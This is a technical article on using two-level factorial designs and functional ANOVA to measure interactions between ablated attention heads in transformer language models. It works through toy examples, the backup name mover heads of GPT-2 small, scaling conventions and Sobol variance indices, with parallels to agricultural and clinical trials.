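# Functional ANOVA and Factorial Designs for Interactions Among Ablated Model Components

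## Ablation effects that do not add up

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design the training, but the training sets the numbers inside the network, so the finished system comes with no explanation of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for working this out. Researchers split the network into components, propose a role for each, and test the proposals. A common test is to switch a component off and measure how the output changes.

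Switching off several components at once often changes the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from switching off each one alone. Statisticians have methods for studying such interactions. A factorial experiment varies several factors together, instead of one at a time, to show how the effect of each depends on the state of the others. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a function of several variables into an average, a term for each variable alone, and terms for combinations of variables. Both methods apply to neural networks if each component is treated as a factor with two states, on and off.

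### Components, outputs and interventions

The language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes all these parts as sharing one channel, the residual stream. At each position, the stream starts as a vector that encodes the token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own contribution.

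The components are usually heads, MLP layers or neurons. These units are more convenient than natural, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Ablation effects can fail to add up whichever units a researcher picks.

After its last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. Many ablation studies track a single number, the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. When the difference is zero, the model gives both answers the same probability.

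Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, an average, or a value from another input, while the rest of the network runs as usual. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. Activation patching is a more targeted version that uses the component's output on a different prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of saving an MLP layer's output on "The Louvre is in" and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the logits then move from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark.

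### Two redundant heads

In this example, a model has two heads, A and B, that do much the same job, and Y is its logit difference. Four runs cover every combination of intact and ablated heads.

| Heads ablated | Y | Change from intact |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | |
| A | 7 | −1 |
| B | 7 | −1 |
| A and B | 2 | −6 |

A researcher who ablates one head at a time sees two minor components, each worth 1 out of 8, and would predict a loss of 2 from removing both. The actual loss is 6. The interaction between A and B is the discrepancy, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

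−6 − (−2) = −4, or, written with the four outputs, 2 − 7 − 7 + 8 = −4.

Ablating B changes the output by −1 when A is intact and by −5 when A is ablated, and the difference between these two effects is the same −4. An interaction means that B's contribution depends on the state of A.

The effects of ablating A and B can fail to add up, even though every head adds its output to the residual stream, because later layers apply non-linear functions to the sum and later heads take their input from what earlier heads have added. Changing one head's contribution can therefore alter what the rest of the network does with the other's. The two effects would add exactly if the network stopped right after A and B and the answer were a linear function of the stream.

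The sign of the interaction depends on how the components are arranged. Suppose A and B work in series, with B using only what A supplies, and ablating either or both lowers the output from 8 to 2. Each separate effect is −6 and so is the joint effect, so the interaction is −6 − (−12) = +6. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two arrangements to logic gates. Parallel backups behave like an OR gate, where either part is enough, and serial parts behave like an AND gate, where both are required.

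The word "redundancy" is used for interactions of either sign. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablates all 15 pairs of six heads in a transformer built for particle physics. For one pair in the first layer, the separate drops in logit difference sum to 2.24 and the joint drop is 0.73. The paper labels this strong redundancy, though the interaction (as ablated minus intact) is +1.51, opposite in sign to that of A and B. At least one of the separate drops must exceed 1.1, so removing both heads did less damage than removing that one alone, which differs from the everyday sense of redundancy, where one part is a spare for another.

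### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known real case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56.

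A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this, where a circuit is a subset of components responsible for a behaviour.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
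| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The last row was a surprise because the evidence up to that point suggested that the three name movers wrote the answer, so removing them should have wrecked the behaviour. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured the heads' direct effects on the output again, they found that others had taken over the copying. They gave the name "backups" to the eight that had an effect above 2% (a cutoff they call arbitrary)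 and no other role in the circuit. Both negative name movers also opposed the answer less, and one had begun to support it.

Single ablations had missed the backups because a backup does little while the name movers work. They also understate the importance of the name movers, because the backups compensate when the name movers are ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the size of their single-ablation effects. A documented backup outranked a head that was not a backup with probability 0.60, where chance is 0.5. When they instead ranked heads by how much their effect grew once the name movers were ablated, the probability rose to 0.94. This second ranking uses the same comparison as the −5 and −1 for head B.

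Wang and colleagues guessed that models develop backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity, but they did not test the idea. Later work complicates the view that these heads act as backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, report that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like a response to damage is opposition between heads that already exists in the intact model.

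Compensation is well established, including in larger models. McGrath and colleagues found it between whole layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of compensation in GPT-2 XL, a much larger relative of GPT-2 small, after the ablation of ten retrieval heads. Changes in other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of that, and heads that suppress the answer supplied another 0.32 by suppressing it less.

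### Checking whether effects add up

In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, a companion post to their mathematical paper *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris warn that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. This assumption is easy to miss when heads are ranked by single-ablation effect, because the ranking leaves out interactions, but using it to choose a group of heads to remove or keep assumes that the effects add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that most studies do this, and that group knockouts of the kind that exposed the backups scale badly and are no longer standard practice.

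MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that needs few runs. It compares the effect of ablating a group of components together with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. For a group of ten, this takes eleven ablations and one intact run. If the two values differ, some members interact, though the check does not identify which. If they match, either there are no interactions or the interactions cancel, as they would if one pair interacted at −4 and another at +4.

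Gong and colleagues ran this comparison on the IOI heads, using zero ablation. They report the drop in logit difference (intact minus ablated), so positive numbers here mean damage. The intact logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The effects of removing a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive, so removing eleven heads does not always produce this excess.

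In the first row, the three name movers pass the check by themselves, with 0.28 against 0.30, so their effects nearly add within the group. But the check covers only the heads in the group, and the heads that matter here are outside it. Passing is therefore weak evidence of additivity unless there is some reason to think the group is complete.

The last row also includes a small amount of cancelling. Ablating the name movers and the backups together causes a drop of 1.30, which exceeds the sum of the two group drops, 0.28 and 0.30, by 0.72. Within each group, though, ablating the heads together causes a slightly smaller drop than the sum of their separate drops, by 0.02 and 0.07. These shortfalls reduce the overall excess to the 0.63 that the check detects.

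*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a larger group of heads that includes five induction heads, which continue a sequence the model has seen before. Ablating the whole group destroyed far more of the capability than the sum of the losses from ablating the five induction heads and the rest separately. The paper interprets this as a sign of redundancy, which is reasonable, but a single total is not enough to tell whether the excess comes from one strong pair or many weak ones.

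Going beyond a total requires a definition of interaction. The effect of A is −1 with B intact, −5 with B ablated, and −3 on average, and each number is correct under a slightly different definition of the effect. With only two heads, the interaction between A and B is always −4. With a third head, C, it might be −4 when C is intact and −1 when C is ablated, so the experimenter has to fix a state for C or average over its states. Different definitions can then give different numbers from the same runs, so a researcher needs a reason for choosing one.

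Testing every on/off combination of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit would take 2²⁶ runs, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The performance gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

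## Ablations as factors in a two-level factorial experiment

A century ago, agricultural researchers faced the problem of interacting effects because the amount a fertiliser adds to a crop could depend on what else was in the soil. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Ronald Fisher (1926), a statistician at the Rothamsted research station in England, recommended varying several things together, contrary to the standard advice to change one at a time. He compared a good experiment to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" put to Nature.

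His colleague Frank Yates worked out definitions that statisticians still use. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) compared two experiments that Rothamsted had been running since the 1850s. On Broadbalk, a wheat field, the evidence for most minerals came from a single pair of plots. On Hoosfield, a barley field, the plots covered every combination of potash or none, superphosphate or none, and four nitrogen treatments, so almost the whole field contributed to each comparison. The yields also showed how the response to one fertiliser changed when another was present.

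Yates also worried that results might not hold under other conditions. Suppose one researcher tests fertilisers on a single variety of a new crop, and a colleague later finds a better variety. Nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to the new variety, because nobody has tested the two together. Ablation studies have the same problem, because the effect of ablating a name mover in an intact model may not hold when its backups are ablated too.

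### From fields to heads

A two-level factorial experiment has n factors with two levels each, and a run for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, or cells. In an ablation study, the levels are intact and ablated, and the output Y in each cell is usually an average over a fixed set of prompts. The four runs on heads A and B were a factorial experiment with n = 2.

A factor can also be a group of components that the experimenter switches together. The group ablations in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* form a 2×2 experiment, with the five induction heads as one factor and the rest of their group as the other. In the four models where the five heads matter on their own, the losses from ablating each factor separately sum to well over the loss from ablating both. The paper reports the opposite elsewhere, with a joint loss greater than the sum, so even the sign of this interaction varies between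 models.

The method assumes that each switch controls its intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a natural way of zeroing one head violates this assumption. It zeroes a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads' contributions, so the slice contains a little of every head. Huang compared this method with a corrected one, which zeroes the head before the mixing, on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. A factorial analysis of the faulty switches would still produce main effects and interactions, but they would not measure the effects of individual heads.

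Some studies already treat heads as factors. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablates individual heads and combinations of them in one layer of Pythia-14M at checkpoints throughout training. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes blocks of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B, treats every head in a block as an on/off factor, and measures the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. The 96 heads in a block give 2⁹⁶ cells, far too many to run, so the study samples cells and fits a statistical model to the results. Using the fitted model to choose which heads to prune preserved more accuracy than using a model with no interaction terms. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted variation in the deeper layers.

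### Eight runs with a third head

All the cells of a three-head design fit in a small table. Suppose a head C, earlier in the network than A and B, supplies information that both depend on. When C is ablated, the output is 2 regardless of whether A or B is ablated.

| Ablated among A and B | Y with C intact | Y with C ablated |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 8 | 2 |
| A | 7 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |

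A simple effect is the change from ablating one component while each of the others stays in a specified state. Head A has four simple effects, one for each combination of states of B and C.

| State of B and C | Simple effect of ablating A |
|---|---|
| both intact | 7 − 8 = −1 |
| B ablated, C intact | 2 − 7 = −5 |
| B intact, C ablated | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| both ablated | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The main effect a(A) is the average of the four simple effects, −1.5. It also equals the mean output of the four runs with A ablated (3.25) minus the mean of the four with A intact (4.75), so all eight runs contribute to it. Head B has the same main effect, by symmetry. For C the simple effects are −6, −5, −5 and 0, so a(C) = −4.

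On a farm, this averaging also reduces noise, because two plots with the same treatment give different yields. A network normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same prompt, so there is no such noise to reduce. Averaging still bases the conclusion on a wider range of conditions, which Fisher considered the most important benefit.

A two-way interaction measures how much ablating one component changes the effect of another, averaged over the states of the rest. For A and B, the change is −4 with C intact, as before, and 0 with C ablated, so a(AB) = −2. For A and C, it is +1 with B intact and +5 with B ablated, so a(AC) = +3, and a(BC) is also +3. The interactions with C are positive because C is in series with both heads.

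The three-way interaction a(ABC) is the change in a two-way interaction when the third component is ablated. Ablating C changes the interaction between A and B from −4 to 0, so a(ABC) = 0 − (−4) = +4. Ablating B changes the interaction between A and C from 1 to 5, which gives the same answer. The three-way interaction is +4 in this network because A and B can back each other up only while C is supplying them.

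K factors have 2ᴷ − 1 such effects: K main effects and one interaction for each set of two or more factors (Dasgupta, 2012, *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*). Three heads therefore have three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. With the overall mean, which is 4 here, that makes eight numbers, as many as there were runs, and a researcher can recover every output exactly from them.

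Biologists use the same quantities to study mutations, whose effects are also not additive. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, describe a "background-averaged" measure of interaction that is identical to a(S), with mutation in place of ablation. They also warn that interactions can be absent at low orders but present at higher ones, so finding no interaction between any two heads would not rule out one among three.

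Changing one factor at a time takes only four runs, one with the model intact and one with each head ablated. The effects are −1, −1 and −6. These are three of the table's twelve simple effects, each measured with everything else intact, and no interaction can be computed from them. A fifth run, with all three heads ablated, allows the check that MacLeod and colleagues suggest. The separate effects sum to −8 and the joint effect is −6, a discrepancy of +2. The check correctly detects an interaction, but its positive sign would suggest parts in series and would not reveal the backup pair, because the interactions involving C outweigh the −4 between A and B.

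Results from single-factor experiments also depend on the state in which the experimenter holds everything else. Yates gives an example from an experiment on peas, where each yield is the total in pounds from six plots.

| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen | Effect of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No potash | 317.3 | 365.1 | +47.8 |
| Potash | 307.5 | 327.1 | +19.6 |

A researcher who tested nitrogen only on land already treated with potash would have found less than half the benefit. Yates notes that the interaction was not statistically significant, but that if it was real, this researcher would have wrongly dismissed nitrogen as trivial. Ablation studies usually test a component with the rest of the model intact, and the corresponding mistake would be to dismiss head A.

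### Three scalings of the same interaction

Any of these effects can be calculated by adding up the outputs with the right signs. Bai, Liu and Tabord-Meehan (2023), in *Inference for Matched Tuples and Fully Blocked Factorial Designs*, set out the general rule. Code each factor as +1 or −1, here +1 for ablated and −1 for intact. The sign of a run in the contrast for a set S is the product of the codes of the components in S. For A and B, the sign is plus when both heads are in the same state and minus when they differ. With the four C-intact runs first, the signed sum is

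8 − 7 − 7 + 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −4.

Authors then divide this sum by different numbers, which is a common source of confusion between papers. Write |S| for the number of components in S. The three conventions are:

- **Averaged difference of differences:** divide by 2ⁿ⁻|S|, the number of states of the other components. This gives a(S), the quantity used so far.
- **Yates's effect:** divide by 2ⁿ⁻¹, whatever the size of S. Bai and colleagues use this scaling too.
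- **Regression coefficient:** divide by 2ⁿ. This is the coefficient from a regression of the output on the ±1 codes and all their products.

| Effect | Signed sum | a(S) | Yates's effect | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and likewise B | −6 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| C | −16 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| AB | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| AC, and likewise BC | +6 | +3 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| ABC | +4 | +4 | +1 | +0.5 |

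The interaction between A and B is therefore −2, −1 or −0.5, depending on the convention. Main effects are the same in the first two conventions, so two papers can report the same main effects but interactions that differ by a factor of two or more.

The choice also changes which effects look large. The three-way interaction ties with the main effect of C as the largest in the table when measured by a(S), but ties with AB as the smallest when measured by regression coefficients. A claim that high-order interactions are large or negligible therefore means little without a stated scaling.

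Each convention has its uses. The averaged difference a(S) is the easiest to interpret, because it is in logits and says how much one effect changes on average when another component is ablated. Yates gave two reasons for his version. It makes the estimates of all the effects equally precise, and it lets a researcher recover any difference between runs by simple addition and subtraction. The effect of ablating A in the intact model, for example, is the main effect of A, minus the AB and AC interactions, plus the ABC interaction:

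−1.5 − (−1) − 1.5 + 1 = −1.

The regression coefficients are the natural choice for dividing up the variance of the output. They are also the Walsh-Hadamard transform of the outputs, known as the Fourier transform in work on functions of on/off variables. Butler and colleagues define the Fourier coefficient of a set of heads T as

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S),

where the sum runs over all sets S of heads left intact and f(S) is the resulting output. Each intact head in T contributes a factor of −1, so F(T) equals the regression coefficient in the table. Other authors let S be the set of ablated heads. That reverses the sign for sets with an odd number of members, including all main effects, and leaves the sign for pairs unchanged. Reporting damage as intact minus ablated, as *Start Making Sense(s)* does, reverses the sign of every effect, pairs included.

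These conventions are easy to mix up. An appendix table in Butler and colleagues' paper converts Fourier coefficients into the Banzhaf interaction index, a measure from cooperative game theory that equals a(T) up to sign. The table gives the index as −2F(T), which is correct for a single head, but the multiplier for a larger set should be (−2)^|T|. For heads A and B, the table's formula gives +1 instead of −2.

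Coding the levels as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1 also changes the coefficients. With all interactions included, the coefficient for A and B together becomes −4. This coefficient, called a Möbius dividend, is the interaction with C intact, not an average over C's states, so in general no rescaling turns it into a(AB).

With only two factors, there are no other factors to average over, so the interaction coefficient with 0/1 coding is exactly four times the coefficient with ±1 coding. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) show this in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, using a trial of text messages for people trying to stop smoking. One set of messages aimed to improve smokers' capability to quit, and another aimed to improve their opportunity to quit. In a logistic regression, the interaction between the two was −0.54 with 0/1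 coding and −0.14 with ±1 coding, a ratio of four apart from rounding. The p-value was 0.019 with both codings because both coefficients test the same hypothesis.

### Main effects when components interact

The main effect of head A, −1.5, does not match any of its four simple effects. Statisticians have argued since 1935 about whether such a number is worth reporting. In the discussion of Yates's paper, Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters want to know simple effects. As Walwyn and colleagues recount, he constructed an example in which the main effects differed considerably from the simple effects. The interaction was real but too small to reach significance, so the experimenter would have had no warning of the difference.

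Yates replied that nobody had claimed the two kinds of effect were identical. He added that using interactions as an argument against factorial experiments is self-defeating, because only a factorial experiment can detect interactions. Two years later he criticized experimenters for studying one factor and guessing at the rest.

The dispute resurfaced in medicine. In 1978 Richard Peto recommended 2×2 trials as a way to get "two independent answers for the price of one". The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, used this design. It assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots), aspirin, both or neither, so every patient counted towards the estimates for both drugs. The main effect of aspirin estimates the effect of aspirin alone only if the two drugs do not interact. In ISIS-2, their effects on deaths appeared to be additive.

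Later writers focused on trials where this assumption might fail. Green and colleagues wrote in 2002 that the difficulties might make factorial designs unsuitable for most clinical trials. By 2020, according to a review by Kahan and colleagues, the usual advice was to use a factorial trial for efficiency only when no interaction was expected.

The smoking trial shows what can go wrong. These are the percentages of smokers in each group who reported not smoking a month after assignment.

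| | No capability messages | Capability messages |
|---|---|---|
| No opportunity messages | 41% | 43% |
| Opportunity messages | 43% | 31% |

The main effect of the capability messages is −5 percentage points, the average of +2 and −12. The main effect has the wrong sign for someone who plans to send only those messages, although the +2 is too small to distinguish from zero.

Walwyn and colleagues argue that the fault lies in using a contrast that does not match the question. A main effect is a sound estimate of an average over conditions, and is biased only when used to estimate the effect in one particular condition. They conclude that investigators should first state which effect they want to estimate, and that the advice to avoid factorial designs when interactions are likely applies only to trials meant to estimate the effect of each treatment alone.

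Researchers running ablation studies face the same choice. To find how much the intact model loses without head A, they need the simple effect of removing A from that model, −1. If they plan to remove A and B together, they need the joint effect, −6. The main effect measures how much A matters on average across all the states the other heads could be in, and it can reveal a head whose role is hidden in the intact model.

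The objection to main effects is stronger for ablation than it was for agriculture. Brittain and Wittes (1989) considered main effects useful when the mix of treatments in a clinical trial reflects the mix in medical practice. Agricultural and medical experiments can meet this condition, since fields and patients do receive many combinations of treatments. Ablation experiments generally do not, because hardly anyone uses a language model with a random half of its heads switched off.

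Averaging over all states can also hide a head that matters. Two of A's four simple effects are zero only because C is ablated, and those zeros halve the average from −3 to −1.5. Suppose A and B needed k heads like C, and ablating any one of them brought the output down to 2. All k would be intact in only one in 2ᵏ states, so the main effect of A would shrink to −3/2ᵏ. With five such heads it would be about −0.09, although ablating A in the otherwise intact model would have the same effect as before. A small main effect can therefore mean either that a head does little or that the rest of its circuit is already broken in most of the states being averaged. Giving more weight to states with few ablations reduces the problem.

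The main effect still has a precise definition, and reporting the simple effects next to it removes most of the ambiguity. A paper could report A's main effect as −1.5 (−1, −5, 0, 0). Medical journals have moved in this direction. In 2023 Kahan and colleagues extended CONSORT, a widely used reporting standard for trials, to factorial designs. Under the extension, authors should state why they chose the design, which comparisons are the main ones, how large the interaction is, and how precisely it was estimated.

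Listing every simple effect is impossible for a large circuit, since each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit has 2²⁵ of them, about 34 million. A short summary might give a head's effect with every other head intact, its effect with every other head ablated, and the average of all its simple effects. For A these are −1, 0 and −1.5, and none of them reveals the effect of −5 when B is ablated and C is intact. To find an effect like that, researchers must either guess which head is the backup or search through combinations, as Wang and colleagues did with a greedy search.

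## Functional ANOVA: splitting the output and its variance into terms

One of head A's simple effects is −5, which cannot be inferred from their average of −1.5. Variance captures such effects better because it depends on squared differences, so large effects count for more and opposite effects cannot cancel. If the experimenter switches the components independently, the variances of the functional ANOVA terms add up to the variance of the output.

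The method grew out of the same agricultural work as the factorial experiment. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, which divided up the variance of measurements on a grid of factor levels. Wassily Hoeffding extended the method in 1948 to functions of any independent variables, including continuous ones. Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 using a different derivation, and engineers now use it to identify which inputs to a computer model matter.

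### The definition

Let f be a function of several variables, and choose a probability distribution for them. The term for the empty set is the mean of f, written μ. For any other set S, the term is

f_S = (average of f with the variables in S fixed) − (sum of the terms for all smaller sets inside S).

The terms always add up to f exactly, because the term for the full set is whatever the others leave over.

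In the eight-run table, suppose the experimenter ablates each head independently with probability 1/2. All eight cells are then equally likely, so every average is an ordinary mean of runs, and μ = 4. The four runs with A ablated have a mean of 3.25, so the term for A is 3.25 − 4 = −0.75 when A is ablated. It is +0.75 when A is intact. The two runs with both A and B ablated have a mean of 2, which gives the AB term in that state:

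2 − 4 − (−0.75) − (−0.75) = −0.5.

The AB term is also −0.5 when both heads are intact, and it is +0.5 when only one is ablated. At an ablation rate of 1/2, each term is its regression coefficient from the ±1 coding multiplied by the product of the codes.

*SPEX* (2025), a forerunner of *ProxySPEX*, uses this expansion with a switch for each word of a prompt, which either masks the word or leaves it in. It relies on most coefficients being close to zero, which lets it find the large ones without running every combination.

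### Why the variances add

The proof is short for two independent variables X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two heads. The terms are

f₁(x₁) = E[f(x₁, X₂)] − μ,

f₂(x₂) = E[f(X₁, x₂)] − μ,

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − μ − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂),

where E stands for an average over the variables in capitals.

Every term has mean zero. Averaging f₁ over X₁ gives μ − μ = 0, and the same holds for f₂. The interaction term f₁₂ averages to zero over either variable even with the other held fixed. With x₁ fixed, the average of f₁₂ over X₂ is E[f(x₁, X₂)] − μ − f₁(x₁) − 0, which is zero by the definition of f₁.

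The terms are also orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them has mean zero. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent, the mean of f₁f₂ is the product of their means, which is zero. When X₁ is fixed, f₁ is constant and f₁₂ averages to zero over X₂, so f₁f₁₂ averages to zero for every value of X₁. The same argument applies to f₂f₁₂ with the variables exchanged.

The variance of f is the mean of (f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂)². Expanding the square gives three squared terms and three cross-products, and the cross-products have mean zero, so

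Var(f) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + Var(f₁₂).

The proof uses independence twice, once to factor the mean of f₁f₂ and once to ensure that fixing X₁ does not change the distribution of X₂. The result generally fails when the variables are dependent, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*.

### The variance of the eight runs

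At rate 1/2, each term in the eight-run table equals plus or minus its regression coefficient, so its variance is the square of that coefficient.

| Term | Size | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 4 | 59.3% |
| A | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 8.3% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 8.3% |
| AC | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 8.3% |
| BC | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 8.3% |
| AB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.7% |
| ABC | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.7% |
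| All terms | | 6.75 | 100% |

The total matches the variance computed directly from the eight outputs. Their deviations from the mean of 4 are 4, 3, 3 and −2 (five times), so the variance is (16 + 9 + 9 + 5 × 4)/8 = 6.75.

Main effects account for 76% of the variance and interactions for 24%. The scaling of the regression coefficients carries over to these shares. A term's variance is a(S)²/4^|S|, so a high-order interaction can have a small share and still be large in logits.

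### Sobol indices

With more than a few dozen components, there are too many terms to list. Sobol indices summarise them with two numbers per component. The first-order index is the share of variance due to the component's own term. The total index, which *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) credits to Homma and Saltelli, also includes the variance from every interaction that involves the component.

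| Head | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.083 | 0.241 |
| B | 0.083 | 0.241 |
| C | 0.593 | 0.796 |
| Sum | 0.759 | 1.278 |

The first-order indices sum to less than 1 because they leave out the interactions. The total indices sum to more than 1 because the AB term, for example, counts towards both A and B. Owen shows that this second sum is the average number of variables in a term, weighted by variance. A value of 1 would mean that the effects add without interacting.

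*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains how to read the two indices together. A variable with a low total index is unimportant, so researchers can fix it at a default value. If the total index is well above the first-order index, the variable interacts strongly with other variables.

The first-order index alone can be badly misleading. Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, use a standard test function of three variables:

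f = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁).

The first-order index of x₃ is exactly zero, because sin(x₁) averages to zero and so the last term does too, whatever the value of x₃. But the interaction between x₁ and x₃ accounts for 24.4% of the variance, so the total index of x₃ is 0.244. A head would behave the same way if ablating it helped in half of the states of the other heads and did equal harm in the rest.

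The total index also has a useful connection to simple effects. Owen gives a formula for it based on pairs of runs that agree on every variable except one, which gets a fresh random draw. Half the mean squared difference between the two outputs is the variance due to all the terms involving that variable. With on/off switches at rate 1/2, the fresh draw changes the state of the head only half the time, so this comes to a quarter of the mean squared simple effect. For head A, whose simple effects are −1, −5, 0 and 0, the calculation is

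(1 + 25 + 0 + 0)/4 ÷ 4 = 1.625,

which is 24.1% of 6.75, as in the table. Nearly all of it comes from the −5. The first-order index uses the square of the mean simple effect instead, (−1.5)²/4 = 0.5625. The gap between the two is a quarter of the variance of the simple effects, so it vanishes only if ablating A has the same effect in every state.

Owen's formula also lets researchers estimate total indices with fairly little compute. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each randomly drawn ablation pattern requires 145 runs, one for the pattern itself and one for each head with only that head's state switched. The researcher then averages over as many patterns as needed for the desired precision. But the earlier objection still applies, because at rate 1/2 about half of the heads are off in each run.

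A high total index does not show which other components a component interacts with. A's index of 0.241 would be the same if all its interactions were with B, or all with C. To find the partners, a researcher can add the variances of all terms that contain both members of a pair, a quantity Owen calls superset importance. For A and B this is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and for A and C it is 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125. There are 10,296 pairs among 144 heads, so it makes sense to compute total indices first and examine pairs only among the heads with a large gap between their total and first-order indices.

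### Variance shares lose the sign

Squaring removes the difference between backups and parts in series. The first row below repeats the example of the two redundant heads, and the second describes a pair where ablating either head alone causes most of the damage.

| Pair | Both intact | First ablated | Second ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 | −4 |
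| Mostly in series | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | +4 |

At rate 1/2, both pairs have a total variance of 5.5, with 2.25 from each head and 1 from the interaction. Every Sobol index is therefore the same for the two pairs, although removing one head does little harm in the first pair and severe harm in the second. First-order indices also omit the sign of a main effect, so a name mover and a negative name mover could have equal indices while pushing the answer in opposite directions. Variance shares are useful for deciding which terms to examine, but a paper that reports them should also give the signed contrasts.

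*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses variance shares to study contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour words from its prompt even when they are irrelevant. It divides the attention heads that cause this in Llama-3.1-8B into three groups: those that matter for many kinds of fact, those that matter for one family of facts, and those that matter for one narrow type, such as capitals of countries. The experimenters ablated the groups in different combinations and measured how much the right answer recovered relative to the distracting one. A regression with no interactions explained 57.2% of the variance in recovery, and adding all the interactions between groups raised this to 57.8%.

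On average, the effects of the groups approximately add, as the paper concludes. But 42% of the variance remains unexplained even when the regression includes every interaction between groups, so it must come from differences between cases with the same groups ablated. Some of those differences could be interactions. If two groups backed each other up for one type of fact and worked in series for another, the two interactions would cancel in a pooled regression. Fitting the regression separately for each of the 19 types of fact would show whether this happens. The experiment also can't detect interactions between heads within a group, because the experimenters always ablated each group as a whole.

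### Three choices of variable

So far, the variables have been on/off switches, and the variance has come from the experimenter's choice of what to ablate. The mathematics works equally well for other variables. Some interpretability research treats the components' activations as the variables, and some treats properties of the prompt as the variables and an activation as the output.

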